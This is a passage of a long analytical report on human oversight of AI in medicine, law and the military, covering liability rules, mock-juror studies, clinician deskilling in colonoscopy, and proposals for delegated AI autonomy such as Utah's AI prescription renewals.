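One missed bleed doesn't prove that the software was defective. If the manufacturer correctly said that it misses 5% of bleeds, the patient may have been unlucky. The patient's claim would be much stronger if the software missed 30% on the hospital's type of scanner and the manufacturer hadn't disclosed this in the instructions. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the radiologist made a mistake too. This makes it harder to shift the blame onto the person overseeing the software, at least when the software was defective.

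The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, so it doesn't help someone who wrongly loses a job offer or a state benefit. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law that might have helped, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless hospital or public authority therefore still depend on each country's law.

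### When a score counts as the decision

The duty to explain has developed separately, mostly through cases about credit. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so an organisation can try to avoid the restriction by having a person approve the output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

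A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in outline, kept the details secret, and argued that the lender makes the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the woman might have got no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

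In February 2025, the court specified what such an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used the personal data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't define "draws strongly". In that case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. It is unclear how the court would treat a caseworker who follows a score two-thirds of the time, or a radiologist who nearly always accepts the software's answer because it is nearly always right. An organisation might therefore encourage overrides to show that its staff make the decisions. Green criticises official guidance for creating the same incentive, because people's overrides often make decisions worse.

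### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Few lawsuits about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

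| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. They were only slightly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake, and with roughly 260 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. Participants were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI fails.

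In a second experiment by the same team, 282 people read about a case in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

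A hospital could adopt this order to reduce its legal risk, but the trial by Everett and colleagues gives no evidence that doing so would catch more errors. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist's defence if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

Experts show a similar preference for following AI. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting its advice higher:

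| | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended an unusual dose, every group gave similar ratings to accepting and rejecting its advice. The American result matches that of an earlier experiment with 2,000 people, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The German physicians stood in for court-appointed experts, who may have more specialised knowledge.

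Some people assign part of the blame for an accident to the AI itself, which can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% gave some of it to the AI. They were then told that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI.

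In a hospital, the user would often be the clinician, so this is some evidence that jurors can make clinicians a crumple zone. Shifting blame to the victim can be even more costly. A patient who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury would get $99,000 in most American states, but may get nothing in the few that keep the old rule of contributory negligence.

All of these participants read short descriptions. They did not hear from lawyers or witnesses, or deliberate with other jurors. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of real verdicts, but a correct AI flag had such a large effect that a patient's lawyer would probably emphasise it.

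### The incentive to defer

American malpractice law can already hold physicians responsible both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice, which *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) calls a "double bind". Experiments suggest that the two risks are unequal.

Suppose the CT software flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clean, and two do show a bleed. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 flags, 98 patients avoid unnecessary tests and two come to harm. A jury may hear about those two and will learn that the AI was right about them, but it will never hear about the other 98. If the radiologist accepts every flag, 98 patients have tests they didn't need and hardly anyone sues. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

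Deferring to the AI is sometimes the right choice for patients. If a missed bleed does more than 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the radiologist should accept all 100 flags. If it does ten times as much, dismissing them is much better. But a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to accept the flags in either case. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists overrode most of the AI's extra-high-risk flags. If courts punished every such override that turned out badly, radiologists would probably recall many more healthy women.

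This incentive mainly encourages radiologists to accept the AI's flags. It doesn't explain why they miss cancers that the AI hasn't marked, since the jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed about as harshly as one who had no AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether fear of liability changes how clinicians respond to real AI output. The best field evidence comes from courts, where Albright found that Kentucky judges became more lenient once they could place some of the blame on an official recommendation.

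Courts could weaken the incentive by letting jurors hear how often the AI raises false alarms. Hospitals could also promise not to discipline staff for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover their full compensation from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims don't lose money when jurors blame the machine. However, a slightly careless clinician could then have to pay for a mistake that was mostly the vendor's.

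### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit misquoted earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order about a state law on diversity programmes in schools named people who weren't part of the lawsuit and quoted words that weren't in the law. Lawyers in each case pointed out the errors.

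Senator Charles Grassley asked the judges what had happened and published their replies in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both said their drafts had gone out before the usual checks and described tighter procedures.

The judges had full authority over the orders, and their staff could have found the errors by looking up the sources, so these were not moral crumple zones. The case better illustrates the difference between liability and the duty to explain. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, whereas lawyers who file invented citations have been fined. The people affected got corrected rulings within days or weeks, but the public explanation came three months later, and only after a senator asked for it.

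### The school strike in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-based military system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Accounts differ on what role AI played in the strike. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in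 the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Even if a human approved the strike, that person may not have been able to prevent it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. But many teams may have worked in parallel, and officers may have approved some targets weeks earlier, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. An investigation would have to establish what the approver saw, how old the information was, and whether there was time to check it.

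The families have almost no chance of compensation through American courts, because the law that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising from both combat and injuries abroad. For them, accountability depends largely on whether the Pentagon publishes its findings.

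## Will experts keep the skills that oversight needs?

Blaming an overseer for missing an AI's error is fair only if they had the skill to catch it. Experts build and keep that skill largely by doing the work themselves, and AI now does some of that work.

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched, ready to take over. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may be inexperienced when taking over. By then the process is already behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual. Companies could overlook the problem at first because their operators had once run the plants by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She concluded that companies may need to spend the most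 on training operators for the systems that least often need human help.

Similarly, a radiologist who reviews CT software's output can catch a missed bleed only if they can find it without the software's help.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning the AI's mistakes

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing three risks. Deskilling means that a doctor loses an ability. Never-skilling means that a trainee doesn't develop the ability, because AI does the work they would have learned it from. Mis-skilling means that a doctor learns the AI's mistakes, as when a radiologist sees software mislabel calcium deposits as blood so often that they start to do the same.

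*AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling is the easiest to detect because earlier assessments show what the doctor could once do. A trainee has no such record, so a hospital would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to those who learned without it. Mis-skilling could be even harder to notice, because the doctor and the AI would agree.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

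*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
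|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

The study can't prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. But these counts exclude screening colonoscopies, so total workload may have risen much less. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier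 ones in ways the records don't show.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, and an unusually high rate tends to come down anyway.

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises published criticism of the study, describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But doctors who had become slightly less careful would presumably miss small growths first.

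These doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before they started using it. This is harder to explain, because similar AI raised detection by about 8 points on average in earlier trials. Something other than AI may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, or the doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for it. The difference could also be due to chance.

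Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse in attention might be much quicker to reverse than a lost skill. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to distinguish the two, but the study had none.

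### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

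| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss remains possible. The trial also could not have detected a decline in finding polyps under 5 mm. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

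Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI altogether.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less likely. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), tracked a centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, although doctors at the centre were using AI in the others. But this was a single centre, and three years of practice could have offset a loss of skill. Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss, but a smaller or temporary one remains possible.

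### Learning the job with AI

The little evidence from colonoscopy suggests that training with AI does not weaken trainees' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the AI's frequent alerts.

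The six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and individual doctors differ a great deal. Among the inexperienced Norwegians, detection ranged from 22% to 46% before they had used AI. Even with 6,000 patients, a 5-point gap between two groups of three doctors could easily come from who happened to be in each group. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that trainees and other less-experienced doctors detect more adenomas while they have AI. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

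Experiments outside medicine are more worrying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some American adults a chatbot while they worked through 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, people who had used the chatbot got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints got 76%, although people chose how to use it.

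Shen and Tamkin found a larger effect among 52 software developers, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Those who learned a task with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. These short experiments can't show what happens over years of medical training. AI that marks a polyp may harm skills less than AI that supplies a finished answer, because the trainee still has to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and judge whether the mark is right.

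### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Experts could also learn where an AI fails by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Physicians saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

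| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| Patients treated, "high" label | 89% | 78% |
| Patients treated, "low" label | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high" label | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating, "low" label | 51 | 47 |

Physicians who followed the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 patients labeled "high", of whom 16 recovered, and 11 labeled "low", of whom 8 recovered. The recovery rate was about the same in both groups, but the drug could seem to work better in the "high" group because more patients there recovered. To discover that the drug was useless, the physicians also had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

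Having untreated patients for comparison was not enough for physicians to recognize that a drug was worthless. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and still gave the drug a rating of 47.

The experiments don't show that physicians trust AI in particular, because no group received labels from a human. An earlier experiment on lay people found much the same effect when the researchers didn't attribute the labels to AI. In practice, doctors also know far more about their patients than a single label.

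Berger and colleagues argue that people can get more out of AI if they have a chance to learn. They have in mind feedback that gives the right answer after each case, and they warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. The physicians learned only whether each patient had recovered, which doesn't show whether the label was right, so the results don't necessarily conflict with this argument.

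A radiologist can learn a lot from a later scan that shows a bleed the software missed. But when a doctor treats a patient for suspected sepsis and the patient recovers, the doctor can't learn much from it, because the patient might have recovered anyway. For decisions like this, the hospital would do better to compare recovery rates and show its doctors the result.

### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Hospitals could schedule similar sessions without AI, but nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so if AI did cause their decline, that much practice did not prevent it.

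Working without AI can also harm patients. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women when they had AI support than when they did not. If a programme that screens 100,000 women read a tenth of its mammograms without AI, it might find about 14 fewer cancers. Radiologists could instead record their own reading before they see the AI's, which would give them practice without depriving the patient of the AI. Experiments have not shown that people catch more errors this way, but the experiments were too short to show whether it preserves skill.

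Simulation avoids the risk to patients. A hospital could give radiologists stored scans with known diagnoses, include rare kinds of bleed, attach some wrong AI outputs, and show the radiologists the right diagnosis as soon as they answer. Bainbridge warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Good results in a simulation also may not carry over to a night shift, since the American radiologists missed far more of the planted cancers at work than in the laboratory.

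*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' use of AI until the trainees have basic clinical competence. This precaution is sensible for tools that write a diagnosis or a plan, but the colonoscopy evidence gives no reason to apply it to every tool. Another option is an assistant that guides trainees without giving them answers. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), such assistants can prevent losses in later performance, but studies have not yet shown that people learn more with them than with no AI.

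A rule for trainees wouldn't protect experienced doctors who meet an unfamiliar illness, because they are beginners with that illness. A course about AI also can't replace practice at reading scans.

### The comparison with aviation

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that professionals should practise without AI, just as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Aviation is a good precedent for scheduling practice as part of the job instead of leaving it to individuals. But it is not evidence that practice prevents automation bias. The same article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, even when they could have checked.

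The comparison with aviation is weaker in other ways. A pilot can fly by hand in good weather at little risk to passengers, while a radiologist who works without AI may miss a cancer. An autopilot that disconnects sounds an alarm, but CT software that misses a bleed gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The skill required also differs between aviation and radiology. A pilot who can land the plane by hand can do what the emergency requires, but a radiologist who reads scans as well as ever may still be unable to catch the errors of software that reads them better. Some people take this as a reason to let such software act alone.

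### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another. But if a lost skill returns slowly, the effects of the AI period would carry over into the period without it, and the trial would underestimate the loss. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning experienced doctors to separate groups that work without AI, with AI for every colonoscopy, or with AI on all but one day a week. The group without AI would show how detection changes over the same period for other reasons, such as a change in patients.

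The trial should last at least three years, because a three-month study can't distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill. Every doctor would perform a block of colonoscopies without AI at the start and again after three months, one year and three years. Each time, they would also review stored videos with AI marks, some of them wrong, so that the researchers could count the errors they caught and the correct marks they rejected. Oversight requires the ability to tell correct marks from wrong ones, but none of the colonoscopy studies measured it. Afterwards, the doctors who had used AI would work without it for six months so that the researchers could see whether any lost skill came back.

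Suppose each block contains 200 colonoscopies per doctor, and the true change in detection varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The trial would then need about 16 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point loss. To detect a 3-point loss, it would need more than 60 per group, several times as many as took part in the Polish or Norwegian study. Withholding AI for three years would be easier to justify for experienced doctors than for trainees, because only the trainees found more polyps with it in Norway.

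Trainees need a separate trial that starts on their first day and continues through their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies. Child-welfare offices could run a similar trial. The call workers in Allegheny County who resisted faulty risk scores had learned the job before the tool existed, and nobody has tested whether people hired since would do as well. A county could hide the score from a randomly chosen half of its new workers for their first year, then give all of them practice files in which some of the scores are wrong.

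## When should AI act without a human approving each case?

Even a highly skilled radiologist may add nothing if the CT software becomes much better at finding bleeds. A hospital could then consider delegation, letting an AI system act within set limits without a human approving each case. Delegation ends real-time oversight of most cases, but people would still set the limits, review results over many cases and withdraw the system if it failed. The hospital would therefore depend more on systemic oversight.

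### The argument for autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI may soon treat some patients better on its own than with a physician checking it. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the argument has three steps:

1. AI alone now does better than physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases.
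2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct it makes the results worse.
3. Autonomous AI could therefore give the best care in some kinds of clinical work, and may be ready for it by 2030.

Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

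That is a reason to check which studies they set aside. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This seems fair, since newer models can probably do what older ones could and may also succeed where older ones failed.

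Most of their evidence for the first step comes from simulations. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is a promising task to delegate to AI because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong.

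### What the newest diagnostic results add

Stronger evidence for the first step came two months later. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science*. The AI and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

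The reference materials matter because an earlier test of MAI-DxO did not let the physicians use them. In that test, the AI was right about four times as often as the physicians on 56 hard cases and spent an average of $2,396 on tests, compared with their $2,963, according to Physicians Practice (2026). In the *Science* study, the AI was still right a little over twice as often on the hard cases.

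Simulated cases don't settle how well an AI would do with real patients. Unlike simulated patients, real ones may misunderstand a question or leave out how much they drink. Published hard cases also have an unusual diagnosis to find, and most people with a headache don't have one, so these cases can't show how many healthy people the AI would send for scans. A correct diagnosis also may not improve the patient's outcome. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, better treatment plans did not clearly improve outcomes.

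### Does human review always make a stronger AI worse?

For the second step, Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and on a similar review of clinical studies. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. They attribute these results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is known to be better, and to the loss of skill through relying on AI.

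These results come from one common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer to every case and can change it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI.

The loss also varies between studies. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored only 2 points below the AI alone, compared with 16 in the study that Emanuel and his co-authors cite. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so how physicians used the AI may explain only part of the difference.

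The break-even rule shows how the same reviewer can harm or help. In the earlier CT example, reviewing all 1,000 scans raised the number of errors from 50 to 68.

Now suppose the radiologist reviews only the 150 scans about which the software is least certain, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. If the radiologist still corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and spoils about 5% of the right ones, that removes 18 errors and adds 6, so the total falls from 50 to 38. Uncertain scans are probably harder for the radiologist too, but if the radiologist still spoiled only 6 right outputs, correcting 7 of the 30 errors would be enough to reduce the total.

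*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support a clinician on the rest.

A better AI could make even this selective review harmful. If the vendor cut the software's errors to 10, with 6 of them among the 150 uncertain scans, the radiologist would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 7 new ones. The hospital would then have to refer fewer scans or persuade the radiologist to intervene less often.

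The second step is well supported when people review everything a much stronger AI produces, but it doesn't hold for human review in general. No trial on real patients seems to have compared autonomous AI with selective review.

Emanuel and his co-authors also draw a parallel with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human–computer teams by 2017. But in chess both players can see the whole board. A doctor may know that the patient stopped taking the tablets last month, and the AI can't allow for that if nobody has told it.

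They make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. By their argument, the CT software shouldn't work alone yet.

### Reasons for a human decision that don't depend on accuracy

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. Their October 2026 commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), focuses on how doctors choose a treatment after the diagnosis. This involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and good doctors often depart from the guideline to suit the patient. Someone must answer for that decision, and Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor who will answer for it weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Parsons reports no financial interest,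 and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

They argue that a doctor fits treatment to a patient's circumstances better than an AI would. Researchers can test this, and an AI that asks patients about their goals might do well. They also argue that only a person can take responsibility for the result, and no improvement in accuracy would refute that.

Doctors can also fall short of ownership, which Parsons and Rodman say is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision. A doctor who approves forty AI prescriptions in ten minutes doesn't meet that standard, so their argument doesn't support approval as a formality. It also doesn't settle how much accuracy a patient should give up to have a doctor who takes responsibility for the result. Many patients might choose the doctor if the AI were only slightly better, but fewer would if it halved their risk of dying.

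A second reason is that people should be able to challenge decisions about them. EU data protection law allows some fully automated decisions, for instance when a person has consented, but the person can then give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A loan applicant whose file contains someone else's debts needs someone who can correct it, however accurate the system is on average. Because this right applies on request, a lender can respect it without having a person approve every loan, but it must employ people who can understand and reverse a decision.

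Courts have a stronger reason to keep a human in each case. They use the state's power on people who never agreed to it. Part of their authority comes from having a judge who hears those people and gives reasons that a higher court can examine. The preamble to the EU's AI Act likewise states that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. Sentencing also involves judgments about what someone deserves, and no later outcome can show whether those judgments were accurate.

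These reasons don't apply equally to every court decision. A county could let software release people charged with minor offences but require a hearing before a judge to detain anyone. The insurance pilot in Texas worked somewhat like this, because clinicians reviewed the requests that the AI had not approved. The arrangement suits decisions in which a mistaken approval does the person little harm. It suits prescriptions less well, because a medicine that the AI should have refused to renew can injure the patient.

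The objection that machines should never make certain decisions is also central to the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

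### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of AI autonomy, though people often argue as if there were only two. The table applies the five levels to a request to renew lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine that can affect the kidneys and raise potassium.

| Level | What the AI might do |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Show the doctor the last prescription, blood pressure readings and blood tests |
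| A1: advisory support | Recommend a 90-day renewal |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order, which a doctor checks and releases |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Send the renewal to the pharmacy if it meets set conditions, and refer other requests to a doctor |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's blood pressure over months, changing the dose as readings arrive |

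A level describes one action within one workflow, so the same software could be at A3 for renewing lisinopril and at A1 for starting it. Delegation begins at A3, where the AI no longer needs a person's permission for each case. At A2, that permission has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who clicked "approve all" on fifty renewals would not be giving that kind of permission, and the system would in effect be at A3 without A3's safeguards.

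Liu and Liu ask for two documents to govern the AI's authority. The first is a scope of practice, like the one that limits what a nurse may do. For lisinopril, it might cover adults on a stable dose with normal kidney and potassium tests in the past year, and require the AI to have access to those results. The second is a safety case, which connects the permission to evidence from the workplace where the AI is used and states the remaining risks. The hospital would also need a way to withhold, reduce or suspend the AI's authority if, for example, the test results stopped arriving.

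The scale doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and the amount can be large. If physicians check 250 renewals and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and find none unsafe. The hospital would also have to check a sample of its doctors' own renewals for comparison, because the AI's renewals would replace those.

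Good past performance alone doesn't justify letting an AI act without case-by-case approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a system for engineers who install equipment in wells. The system is capable of acting, but its developers restrict it to advice because nobody can independently verify its answers and an engineer can't replace wrongly sized equipment once it is underground. A lisinopril renewal is easier to delegate because a doctor can check it against the chart and usually cancel it, although a few days of the wrong medicine can still do harm.

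*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing clinical AI agents, would require separate permission to act alone for each type of task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit. An agent that succeeded on one ward would therefore still need permission to act alone on another. It would automatically lose some of its autonomy if its results, or the gaps in results between groups of patients, crossed set thresholds.

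*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which includes a survey of clinicians, argues that the minimum conditions for safe autonomous prescribing are so strict that a system meeting them resembles a heavily supervised tool. Whether such a system is still worth using depends on how many cases it can handle alone. Doctors would save a great deal of time if it safely handled 90% of renewals, but if it handled only 20%, the hospital might do better to stay at A2. Liu and Liu also regard greater autonomy as optional, and they have not tested whether their scale makes care safer.

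### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been trying this with real patients since January 2026. Residents can renew about 190 medicines for $4 through Doctronic's AI service. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

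The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the request to a doctor. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor.

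| Phase | Review by physicians | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
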